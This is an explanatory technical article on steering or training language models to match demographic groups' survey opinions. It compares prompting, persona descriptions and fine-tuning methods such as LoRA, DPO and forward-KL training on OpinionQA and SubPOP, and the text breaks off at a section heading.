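# Training language models for a group's opinions instead of prompting for them

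## What does it mean to align a model with a group's opinions?

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. People use these models for advice, drafting and conversation, and many of the questions they ask have no correct answer, such as whether abortion should be legal or whether a city should close streets to cars. A model's answers to such questions match the opinions of some parts of the population better than others. Aligning a model with a group's opinions means bringing its answers closer to those that members of the group give.

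Developers can align a model with a group's opinions in two ways. *Prompt steering* names or describes the group in the model's input and leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. *Group-conditioned training* uses data from the group to change those weights, or the weights of a second model attached to the first. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines both as applying a procedure to a base model and a body of the group's answers to obtain a model meant to take the stance the group most often takes. Other researchers try to match the whole spread of a group's answers instead. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the measurement that much later work uses, treats a model's "opinions" as reflections of those of the people who shaped it, not as the model's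 own.

### Reading opinions from probabilities

A group's *opinion distribution* on a multiple-choice survey question is the share of the group that picks each answer, weighted to correct for who took part. To get a model's opinion distribution, Santurkar and colleagues give it the question with lettered options and the word "Answer:", then look up the probability of each letter as the next token. They ignore every other continuation, treat "Refused" separately, and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

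One of their questions asks how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, with four lettered options from "A great deal" to "Not at all". Under a prompt that cast it as a Democrat, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave the four letters log probabilities of −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiating these and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives about 55% for "A great deal", 45% for "A fair amount", and almost nothing for the other two.

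This is the standard reading, but *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) lists two others: asking the model for 30 sampled answers in a row, or asking it to state the percentages. The paper uses stated percentages because an earlier comparison found that they did best, and because token probabilities tend to concentrate on a few answers far more than human responses do. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, warn against treating the three readings as interchangeable. A model's answers might look narrow on one reading and reasonably varied on another.

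### OpinionQA and the effect of human feedback

The 2023 study's dataset, OpinionQA, draws on 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some later papers use the name OpinionQA for a subset of 500 questions on which groups often disagree. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old.

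None of the nine models matched the American public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the population as a whole than any model was, and for most models the mismatch was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Every model poorly represented people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons, and people who often attend religious services. The researchers point out that, according to OpenAI's published figures, almost none of the workers who rated its models' outputs were over 65. That can't be the whole explanation, since the models that had never learned from such ratings also represented these groups poorly.

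After a base model has learned from internet text, companies usually train it further on human demonstrations and judgements to make it more helpful and better behaved. The base models in the study came closest to the opinions of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income people. More surprisingly, the feedback-trained text-davinci-003 was less representative of the public than the base model davinci. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers resembled the *modal answer* of liberals and moderates, the one that more of them choose than any other, and didn't reflect the disagreement inside those groups. For example, its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*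 (2023), a policy brief on the same work, made the loss of representativeness one of its main points.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Olmo 3, and found that the base version was closer to the human distribution in every condition. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also reports that current post-training makes models match human distributions less closely, though it helps on many tasks with objective answers. The political lean also persists, though it is small on this measure. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on OpinionQA and found it closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1.

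The main reason to consider training is that naming a group in the prompt only modestly improved most of the 2023 models' match with that group's opinions and removed none of the disparities between groups. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that OpinionQA is in English and covers one country, and that it is an open question whether a model that matches a group on multiple-choice items also does so in free conversation. A close match may also be undesirable, for instance where a group holds racist views.

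### How training changes a model

The 2023 researchers offered OpinionQA as a probe and cautioned against optimising for it indiscriminately, but it has since become training material. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), for example, selects the questions on which two opposed groups give different majority answers (200 for political party, 156 for education, 104 for religion) and expands them into a training set. Models are trained on such data with a few general techniques, none of which was originally developed for opinions.

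Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired output, adjusting the weights to make the target text more probable given the input. For a group, the target can be replies that argue for its most common answer, or the survey percentages themselves, as in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025). Updating every weight produces a new model as large as the old one, which gets expensive with many groups. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead freezes each original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 12,288 rows and columns and the thin matrices have an inner dimension of 4, training adjusts about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. A small set of added weights like this is called an *adapter*. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters,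 using adapters cut the storage for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so the shared model and a hundred adapters fit in about 354 gigabytes. An operator can swap adapters in and out of one shared model, which makes it practical to train one for each group.

A second family of methods learns from comparisons. A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one somebody preferred. Zhao and colleagues build such pairs out of survey data: the preferred response argues for the group's modal answer, the rejected one for some other option. A *reward model* then learns to give each response a score r, usually on the assumption that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

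P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The chance that a response is chosen depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The formula has no term for who is judging, which matters a good deal when the judges disagree.

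*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, does without the separate reward model. They start from the fact that the penalised reinforcement-learning problem has a known best solution, in which the probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Solving that for r expresses the score through the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. This leaves a loss that ordinary training can minimise:

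loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and the constant β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. At the first step both ratios π/π₀ equal one, so the loss for every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most effect on the update.

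### Steerable, distributional and Overton pluralism

A model that has successfully learned a group's opinions could still answer a contested question in different ways. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?"

*Overton pluralism* is the goal of covering the range of reasonable views in one response. The model would set out the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for keeping current access. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance.

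*Steerable pluralism* is the aim that a model answers faithfully for whichever group or perspective the user specifies. If the user tells it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should argue consistently from that priority. The danger is that the model stereotypes the group. Its answers can change a lot when a group is named and still misrepresent what that group's members think.

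*Distributional pluralism* is the aim of having a model give each answer as often as people in a specified population do. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in those proportions when asked many times. A harmful view that is common in the population would then also be common in the output. The choice of population also matters. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of an option and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall 50%.

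A model can be both steerable and distributional. Suh and colleagues aim for both by training a model to take the name of a group and reproduce the spread of that group's answers. Zhao and colleagues pursue only the steerable aim. They score whether the model's preferred stance is the group's most common answer, because they argue that a chat assistant takes one stance per conversation, and they make no claim about the spread. Overton pluralism is much less common in this literature, accounting for four of the 38 combinations of aim and population that Wu and Bodhwani coded.

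### Measuring the gap

The *opinion gap* is the measured distance between a model's opinion distribution and the group's. Survey answers usually have an order, which the distance should reflect. If everybody in a group answers "A great deal", a model that always picks "A fair amount" is less wrong than one that always picks "Not at all", but a measure that ignores order treats the two alike. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. For ordered options, this equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals at each option. Dividing by the number of options minus one puts the result between 0 and 1.

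Take a made-up question with four ordered options, a group's answers, and two models.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Distance from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | – |
| Prompted model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Trained model | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.083 |

The group's running totals are 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 1. The prompted model's are 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 1, so the differences are 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0. They sum to 1.05, and dividing by 3 gives 0.35. For the trained model, the differences are 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. They sum to 0.25, and dividing by 3 gives 0.083.

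The human figures are estimates from a sample, so a distance of zero is not a realistic target. Two random samples of the same group would differ, and the distance between them is the *sampling floor*, below which no method can be shown to improve. Suh and colleagues estimate it by redrawing respondents from the survey data at random, with replacement, and averaging the redrawn sample's distance from the original over 1,000 repetitions. On the 500-question version of OpinionQA they get 0.031 across 22 groups, but the floor is much higher for small groups, at 0.089 for Muslims compared with 0.012 for white respondents. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the options scores 0.178. The chat version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, prompted with the group's name, did worse at 0.308, while the base version scored 0.173.

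The *share of the gap closed* is the fall in distance divided by the difference between the starting distance and the floor. With a floor of 0.03, the trained model in the example closes (0.35 − 0.083) / (0.35 − 0.03), or about 83% of the gap. This share depends heavily on the starting distance. If a better prompt had already reduced the distance to 0.20, the same trained model would close only 69% of the gap.

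The example also shows how much the choice of score matters. The group's modal answer is option 1 and the trained model's top answer is option 2, so a test that checks only the modal answer would count the trained model as wrong, just like the prompted one. Such a test can also make a model seem closer to a group than it is. Judged by its modal answers, text-davinci-003 looked highly representative of Democrats. A small distance can also hide an omission. Wu and Bodhwani describe a group that splits 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three answers and a model that predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the answers are ordered, the distance is only 0.05, but the model gives no probability to the answer that a tenth of the group chose.

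### From a label in the prompt to separate weights

The methods for closing the gap can be roughly ordered by how much of the information about a group is in the input and how much is in trained weights. At one end, Zhao and colleagues test a one-line prompt that names only an attribute and a value. This line must be included every time the model answers. A fuller prompt adds evidence, such as the group's recorded answers to similar questions. Group preference optimization goes further by training a module to predict a new group's answers from a few examples. Mixture and personalized reward models represent differences between people in the model that scores responses.

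Methods further along change the language model's own behaviour. Suh and colleagues train one adapter on 22 groups together. The prompt still names the group, and training changes how the model uses that name. Zhao and colleagues train a separate adapter for each of 13 groups, on between 13,500 and 28,170 preference pairs per group, and each adapted model answers for its group without a label in the prompt. The furthest option is a complete set of weights for every group, which takes another 350 gigabytes per group for a model the size of GPT-3.

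## How far can a prompt move a model toward a group's opinions?

Training a model for a group's opinions is worthwhile only if it works better than a good prompt. Researchers disagree about how well prompts work, partly because they describe groups to models in different ways and score the results differently.

### Ways of describing a group

The simplest form of prompt steering is a label, such as "You are male". Many prompts add an instruction to answer as a member of the group. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, tell the model to answer from the perspective of a person with a given attribute. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) has the model answer as an average person born and living in a given country.

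*Persona prompting* usually describes an individual. *More Is Not More* (2026) uses increasingly detailed descriptions. The least detailed gives only a job. The next introduces Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman who teaches at an elementary school in Atlanta. A version of about 60 words adds details like her income, religion and political leaning, and the longest adds roughly 150 words on her experiences, values and worries. The description can also be in the first person. One of the two templates in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) is an interview in which the person states their own details.

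A prompt can also contain examples of what somebody thinks. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, insert statements that fit a trait, such as "It's important to keep very organized and clean", and ask the model whether it would say other things. With survey data, the examples can be a real person's answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) turns the answers of a country's respondents into personas, prompts the model with each one, and averages the probabilities to get a prediction for the country. Such prompts need individual survey records, so they lose much of the advantage a label has over training.

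### How much personal details can predict

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, first measured how much there was for a model to predict, using regression to estimate how far people's ratings of a text depend on who the rater is. Across ten datasets of ratings for toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities, the raters' recorded details explained at most about 11% of the variation, and only 1.4% for politeness. By contrast, a fuller set of details, including attitudes and habits, explained about 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

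They then gave such details to language models. On questions from the same election survey, one of the best models recovered about 81% of the variation that the regression could explain. Where the details explained less than 10% of the variation, though, even the best models often recovered almost nothing. The models are now old, but the limit comes mostly from how little details like age and income reveal about a person's opinions. A newer model might still find combinations of details that a simple regression misses.

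*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether describing a person helps a model predict that person's survey answers. Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B answered questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, with and without a description of each American respondent. The description covered up to eight attributes, including gender, age, religion and occupation. Over 31 questions and more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, Llama-2-13B picked the person's actual answer 37.0% of the time without the description and 36.6% with it. Qwen3-4B did so 39.1% of the time without it and 39.8% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and random guessing would score 27.3%.

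The largest shifts came on a few questions and in small subgroups, where chance has a large effect. For the four farm owners in the sample, the description raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 33.6% to 39.5% and lowered Llama-2-13B's from 41.1% to 38.7%. Both models are small, and the researchers drew only one answer per question.

This experiment scores predictions about individuals, and a model could get most individuals wrong while getting a group's percentages right. But a similar limit applies to groups, because people who share an attribute answer much like everyone else if that attribute explains little of the variation in answers. A faithful model's answers should then hardly change when the prompt names the group.

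Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) report results more favourable to personas in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*. They tested six open-weight models on four surveys from the United States and Germany, taking 20 questions from each survey, half with very varied answers and half with near-consensus answers. Each persona had five attributes, chosen separately for each question, and the score compared the predicted answers of the whole sample with the real ones. Personas brought the predictions closer to the real distribution with every method of choosing attributes. They worked better on the divisive questions, while the models without personas did better on the near-consensus ones. This makes sense, because a model given the same prompt thousands of times tends to repeat the same answer, which is about right only if most people agree.

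The choice of attributes probably explains much of the contrast with the February study. Fröhling and colleagues could draw on nearly everything in the survey, including answers to related questions. Attributes that statistical methods linked to the target question worked best, and those the language models picked did worse. Finding good attributes therefore takes survey data. A better match for a whole population also doesn't show that the model reproduces any one group's opinions accurately.

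### Labels and richer personas

In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (October 2026), Lee, Perelli and colleagues directly test how well a model's answers match those of groups. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet state what percentage of each demographic group would choose each answer on five sets of American survey data, two of them from SocSci210, a collection of social-science experiments. The table gives the total variation distance, where lower is better. It is the share of probability placed on the wrong answers, regardless of their order.

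| Survey | No description | "You are from USA" | Group label |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| OpinionQA, wave 26 | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.178 |
| OpinionQA, wave 29 | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.130 |
| SocSci210, first subset | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.323 |
| SocSci210, second subset | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Average | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.197 |

The group label helped on four of the five, but on average it did no better than a single sentence used for every group. Part of a label's benefit may therefore come from telling the model to answer as an ordinary person, whichever group that person belongs to. A fair test of training should use a prompted model as its baseline.

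Lee and colleagues also had Claude write personas from people's shopping histories, movie reviews and answers to other surveys. These rarely beat the label, partly because Claude had to infer each person's demographics and often assigned personas to the wrong group. Assigning them by true demographics helped. Personas from OpinionQA's wave 29 improved from 0.184 to 0.159 on the General Social Survey, though the label still did better, at 0.151.

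Personas did beat the label when they were built from the target survey and used at least 40% of its questions. With 80% of the questions, the distances on the remaining fifth were 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153 in three runs, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the label. This is a 5% to 15% improvement, but building these personas requires the kind of data that could also train a model.

Evidence on individuals suggests the same. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built prompts from the answers of 500 people in a German household panel and tested them on 183 other questions. Including more answers improved predictions, with diminishing returns, and when the prompt used all the available answers, the raw answers worked better than a narrative summary. But more detail doesn't always help. In an American evaluation they cite, a full persona scored 0.748, 14 demographic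 details scored 0.746 and an empty persona scored 0.734. In another study they cite, transcripts of two-hour interviews raised accuracy on the General Social Survey from 0.74 with demographics alone to 0.83. On that scale, 1 means predicting people's answers as accurately as their own answers from two weeks earlier do.

### Stereotypes and movement in the wrong direction

A prompt can change a model's answers a lot without bringing them closer to the group's. For example, the answers may collapse toward a stereotype. Suppose 60% of a group favours a policy that 50% of the country favours. An unprompted model that puts 50% on "favour" is 0.10 away from the group. If naming the group moves the model to 95%, it gets the group's most common answer right, but its distance from the group grows to 0.35. The model now exaggerates how the group differs from the country and leaves out most of the disagreement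 within the group.

Part of the cause seems to be post-training, which tends to narrow a model's answers. During pretraining, a model does badly if it gives almost no probability to something people write, so it learns to spread its probability over many answers. Later training rewards good responses, and a model can earn a high reward by concentrating on one of them. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which have had this later training. Their score is 0 for a model that spreads its probability evenly and 100 for a perfect match with the human distribution. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered it where they were most divided. A label adds to the problem if the model treats the group as a single typical member, which Hu and Collier offer as one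 explanation for their results.

In September 2026, Occhipinti and colleagues tested how well the stereotype matched real groups. They had 23 open-weight models rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of workplace emails and the intimacy of tweets on five-point scales, then compared the results with ratings from 971 people. They scored closeness as one minus the Wasserstein distance, which here runs from 0 to 1. When the prompt included no profile, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of white and college-educated raters.

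Adding a demographic profile helped 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, left two unchanged and made five worse. The average effect for the instruction-tuned models was close to zero, but the direction of the effect differed by group. Profiles moved these models closer to white raters and men, and further from women, Asian raters and especially Black raters. Closeness to Black raters fell by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The researchers describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups. The education results don't quite fit that description, since closeness rose for raters with no more than a high-school education and fell for those with graduate degrees.

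Black raters' average offensiveness rating was 0.052 above that of all raters on a scale from 0 to 1, but a Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 higher than everyone else's, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Both increases were larger than the actual differences between the raters.

The other failure is that the model responds to the label without moving toward the real group. Asian raters gave lower politeness ratings than average, but an Asian profile raised the models' ratings. A profile can bring a model's ratings closer to the group's even when it shifts them in the wrong direction relative to the average. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, so profiles that raised their ratings usually brought them closer to the human ones. Only five of the 11 profiles shifted the ratings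 in the group's own direction.

In one example from the paper, adding a profile changed the model's answer a lot but brought it only slightly closer to the group's ratings. Four women rated an angry Reddit comment about men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Without a profile, Llama 3.1 70B put 52% of its probability on the second-highest rating. With a female profile, it put 84% on "not offensive at all". The model's answer moved by 0.57 on the distance scale, but its distance from the women's ratings fell only from 0.36 to 0.33. With only four raters here and about six ratings per text in the whole dataset, averages over thousands of texts are much better evidence than any single text. The study also concerns judgements of English texts, not political opinions.

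But opinion surveys show the same problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated Korean citizens with a human survey and finds an average gap of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. On some questions the simulated citizens were nearly unanimous. They were also no better than chance at showing which of two groups favoured a position more, matching the direction of the human difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversing it in 51. Where the human difference was more than five points, they matched its direction in 14 of 39 comparisons and reversed it in 19.

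### Do larger and newer models steer better?

Larger models generally match people better. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on SimBench's 20 datasets and found that scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while ten models scored below zero. But a model can be closer to everybody without being better at distinguishing one group from another. Occhipinti and colleagues found that size correlated strongly with closeness to the raters among instruction-tuned models (0.85), but across all 23 models it had almost no correlation with the improvement from a profile (0.016).

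SimBench also tests how well models predict the answers of specific groups. All five strong models that the researchers examined predicted a named group less accurately than the general population on the same questions, scoring 1.3 to 4.6 points lower. The drop was about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are and about 1 point for groups defined by gender. The researchers picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

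There is some evidence that more advanced models are easier to steer. Miehling and colleagues found that such models moved further and needed fewer example statements. But they moved more readily in some directions than in others, and many already leaned one way before any steering. Their benchmark tests traits such as conscientiousness and subscribing to utilitarianism by checking whether the model agrees with matching statements. It therefore measures how closely a model follows the prompt, without comparing its answers to those of a real population. If a model has learned a stereotype of a group, following the prompt more closely will make it reproduce that stereotype more fully.

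There are few results on recent models. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, which reached about 79% accuracy on their measure, but they predicted individuals from long records rather than groups from labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was Lee and colleagues' main model and did best on SimBench, dates from February 2025. The leading models of late 2026 might contain more information about how groups really differ, but none of these studies tests them.

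### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

Only prompting a model to write a *chain of thought*, text in which it works through a problem before answering, helps it little or not at all in predicting what a group thinks, although the technique helps a lot in mathematics. On SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1 and left DeepSeek-V3's almost unchanged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 with a reasoning budget. The researchers suspect that careful deliberation is a poor model of how people answer surveys. In the German panel study, a thinking mode made models better at ranking people by how high their answers would be, but no better at predicting the answers themselves.

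Training the reasoning gives a different result. Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict a demographic group's most common answer to questions from OpinionQA. They used about 77,000 training examples and 9,000 test examples, with no questions shared between the two sets. In their reinforcement-learning method, the model writes 16 chains of thought for each example. A chain scores 1 if it ends in the group's most common answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes the chains that score 1 more probable.

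| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted reasoning, no training | 53.5% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 67.7% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.8% | 66.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning | 72.3% | 70.2% |

GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, scored 66.3% with prompted reasoning, slightly less than either small model after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the improvement in the table comes from training on survey answers in any form. Reinforcement learning on reasoning adds another 4.6 points for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. The experiment didn't test an untrained model that answers directly, so we can't tell whether prompted reasoning helped or hurt. It also scored only the most common answer, not the spread of answers.

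Llama's reasoning also became harder to interpret after training. The researchers gave the reasoning to another model, without naming the group, and asked it to infer Llama's answer. The other model inferred it correctly 79% of the time from Llama's reasoning before training and 70% from its reasoning after reinforcement learning. The researchers also read a sample of the mismatches from a second dataset, of moral dilemmas, and found that the reasoning discussed both sides. This is arguably a virtue, but it makes the text a weaker guide to why the model chose its answer.

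### What prompting has in its favour

Prompting needs no training run and no access to the weights. Miehling and colleagues point out that most users have neither the computing power nor the access to do anything else. Deleting the label from a prompt also restores the original model exactly, whereas training for one group may change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks.

A user who asks a model for a retired farmer's view knows that the answer is an impression of one, and can ask for another view in the next message. This doesn't hold when a company names the group in hidden instructions. Analysts can also inspect personas built from data, since each simulated answer belongs to a description they can read.

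A prompt can also name a group that no survey covers well enough to train on, such as beekeepers in Norway, but nobody has the data to check whether the model's answers match that group's opinions.

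## How does fine-tuning on survey answers work?

The most direct way to train a model for a group's opinions is to fine-tune it on the group's survey answers. Suh and colleagues built the SubPOP dataset to train their shared adapter this way. Their test of the method is probably the most thorough, though its models date from 2023 and 2024.

### From a label to a set of percentages

Each training example contains a group label, a survey question with lettered options, and the percentage of the group that chose each option. The label is written like a survey question that the respondent has already answered. For people in the South, the prompt includes a question about which part of the United States the respondent lives in, a list of regions, the answer "South", and an instruction to the model to keep that answer in mind. The survey question itself follows, and the prompt ends with "Answer:".

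Training compares the model's probabilities for the option letters with the group's percentages and adjusts the adapter to bring the two closer. The model generates no sentences during training, and the training data includes only the group's percentages, not any one person's answers.

SubPOP has 3,362 questions. The 3,229 training questions come from 53 waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, on topics from online dating to the 2020 election. The other 133 come from the 2022 General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, and serve only as a test. The researchers chose 22 groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion. Combining each training question with each group gives about 70,000 pairs. Every group contributes the same number of pairs, so atheists, who were 0.6% of the respondents in one typical wave, count as much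 as white respondents, who were 66%.

### Forward KL and the modal answer

The training loss is the *forward Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or forward KL:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of the group that gives answer a, q(a) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all the options. The loss is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The made-up group from earlier splits 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 over four options. The prompted model, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, has a loss of 0.51 (using natural logarithms). The trained model, with 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15, has a loss of 0.03.

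Training pushes each option's score up or down in proportion to the difference between the share of the group that chose it and the model's probability for it. The prompted model's probability is 0.30 too low for option 1 and 0.30 too high for option 4, so training pushes option 1's score up and option 4's score down equally hard. The push weakens as the model's probabilities approach the group's shares.

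"Forward" means that the sum is weighted by the group's shares, not the model's probabilities, so forward KL heavily penalises a model for ruling out an answer that people give. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, where the group splits 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the forward KL is infinite. With the roles reversed, the divergence is just 0.12, so a model trained that way could drop minority answers with little penalty. Forward KL is also practical, because minimising it is equivalent to ordinary training on every respondent's answer and it works for questions whose options have no order. Suh and colleagues also tried the Wasserstein distance as the loss, but even measured by that distance, the model came no closer to the group's answers than it did with forward KL.

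A simpler approach is to train on only the group's most common answer. For the made-up group, the target would be 100% on option 1. A model that learned this perfectly would be 0.32 away from the group, hardly better than the prompted model's 0.35. The researchers compared the two targets on Llama-2-7B, along with a third approach that repeats each question many times, with the answers in the same proportions as the group's. The table gives the Wasserstein distance from the groups.

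| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Modal answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 100 copies, divided by answer | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| The percentages themselves | 0.106 | 0.121 |

On OpinionQA, training on the most common answer closed about 7% of the gap, and training on the percentages closed 47%. Training on the copies worked almost as well as training on the percentages, as expected from the mathematics, but it requires a hundred times as much data.

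### How much closer the models get

Suh and colleagues trained four models and compared each with the best of several prompts. On OpinionQA, where the sampling floor is 0.031, the distances were as follows.

| Model | Best prompt | Trained | Fall in distance | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 40% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 37% | 47% |
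| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 32% | 41% |

The paper's text reports a fall of 32% to 46%, but its own figures support only 32% to 40%. On the General Social Survey, the fall was 34% to 42%. The trained models also did far better than Modular Pluralism, a method that combines models trained on different communities' writing.

Training made the choice of model matter much less. With prompts alone, the 70-billion-parameter model was 0.035 closer to the groups than the smallest Llama. After training it was only 0.012 closer, and the trained 7-billion-parameter model easily beat the prompted 70-billion one. Even the chat version of Llama-2-7B improved from a distance of 0.308 to 0.109 on OpinionQA. It did less well on the General Social Survey, where it ended at 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the trained base version.

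Still, the best trained model's predictions were about three times as far from the groups' answers as a fresh sample of the same people would be. The prompts were also fairly basic. They used a label, sometimes with five example questions and the group's answers, and the examples often made the predictions worse. The researchers suspect that the required output format was partly to blame. Better prompts might have left less room for training to improve the predictions.

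In the three models tested, a random quarter of the training data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement that the full set did. By extending this trend, the researchers estimate that 25 times as much data, or roughly 80,000 questions if the number of groups stayed the same, would bring Mistral-7B from 0.096 to about 0.07. However, they measured the trend over only a fourfold range of data.

### New topics, new surveys and new groups

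A model could do well on this kind of test by memorising how people answer particular questions, so the training set leaves out all the survey waves that OpinionQA uses. Some of those waves cover topics that appear nowhere in the training data. Llama-2-7B improved on all 14 waves, but by very different amounts. Its distance from people's answers fell by 67% on trust in science, from 0.159 to 0.053, and by 24% on guns, from 0.191 to 0.145.

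The General Social Survey is a harder test than OpinionQA because an organisation other than Pew writes the questions, recruits the respondents and weights the answers. The improvement was about as large on both, which suggests that the models had learned more than patterns specific to Pew's questionnaires. However, both surveys cover the American public, so this result doesn't show whether the improvement extends to other populations.

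The training data also had no age groups. When the prompt named one, the trained Llama-2-7B still closed between 38% and 55% of the gap. For people aged 65 and over, whom the older models in the 2023 study represented poorly, the distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115. On average, the trained model closed 43% of the gap for groups absent from training, compared with 47% for groups in the training set. The weakest results were for people whose race the survey records as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

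The training data already includes answers from people in these groups. For example, people over 65 took part in the training surveys as women, Protestants, Republicans and so on, so their answers are in those groups' percentages. The test shows that a model can work out an unfamiliar label for a familiar population, but not that the method would work for a community that the surveys never reached.

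### Following the label or becoming more human-like

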